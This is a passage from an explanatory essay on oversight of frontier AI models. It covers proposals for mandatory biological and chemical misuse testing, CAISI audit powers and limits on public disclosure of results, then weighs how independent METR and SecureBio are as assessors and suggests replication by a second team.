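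Sherwood-Randall and colleagues go further and want Congress to make developers test their most capable models for biological and chemical misuse before release, keep the results, and repeat the tests after major updates. CAISI, which now relies on voluntary agreements, would gain the power to set thresholds, evaluate models itself, and inspect how companies govern their work. Other groups should be able to reproduce the biological tests, and CAISI could audit them. Companies that failed to comply could face fines.

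Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the tests to establish, among other things, whether a model helps non-experts overcome their lack of tacit knowledge. Only a laboratory trial could establish that, but trials take too long to run before each release. CAISI might therefore have to accept quick tests first and check their results against trials later.

The two proposals would also keep much of the evidence from the public. Under the Belfer Center plan, developers would report biological safety incidents to a secure government database, and Congress would receive anonymized lessons from it. Developers would have to publish their thresholds and safeguards, but detailed test results would go into records for the auditors.

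### The problem of trusted insiders

Whether the checks are done by independent reviewers, embedded assessors or government auditors, the public has to rely on the word of people who have seen more than it has. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected to Anthropic's plan on these grounds a month before METR's staff moved in. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive had compared the assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't make its supervisors leave.

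METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. But the field is small, and a rule that strict could exclude most of the people who know how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

The same few organisations also help to write the rules. STREAM had eight co-authors, including two from METR and two from SecureBio. SecureBio helped to create the Virology Capabilities Test, now evaluates models for Anthropic, and wants the government to require independent evaluations of the kind it carries out. Its proposals may well be right, but it would benefit if governments adopted them.

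METR's published disagreement with Anthropic suggests that insiders don't simply repeat what a company wants to hear. METR also disclosed the deletions, which a less honest assessor could have hidden, and they give readers a reason to treat its conclusions with care. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic chose to give METR this access and could choose not to renew it. A law could give assessors a right to stay and publish, but somebody would still have to choose them.

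Governments could also rely less on any one group by paying a second team, which had no part in writing the tests, to repeat a sample of them on the same version of the model. If the two teams' scores differed widely, officials would know to treat the results with caution, even if neither team could publish its questions. For trials with people, governments could publish the participant numbers and success rates so that anyone could check whether they supported the headline conclusion.
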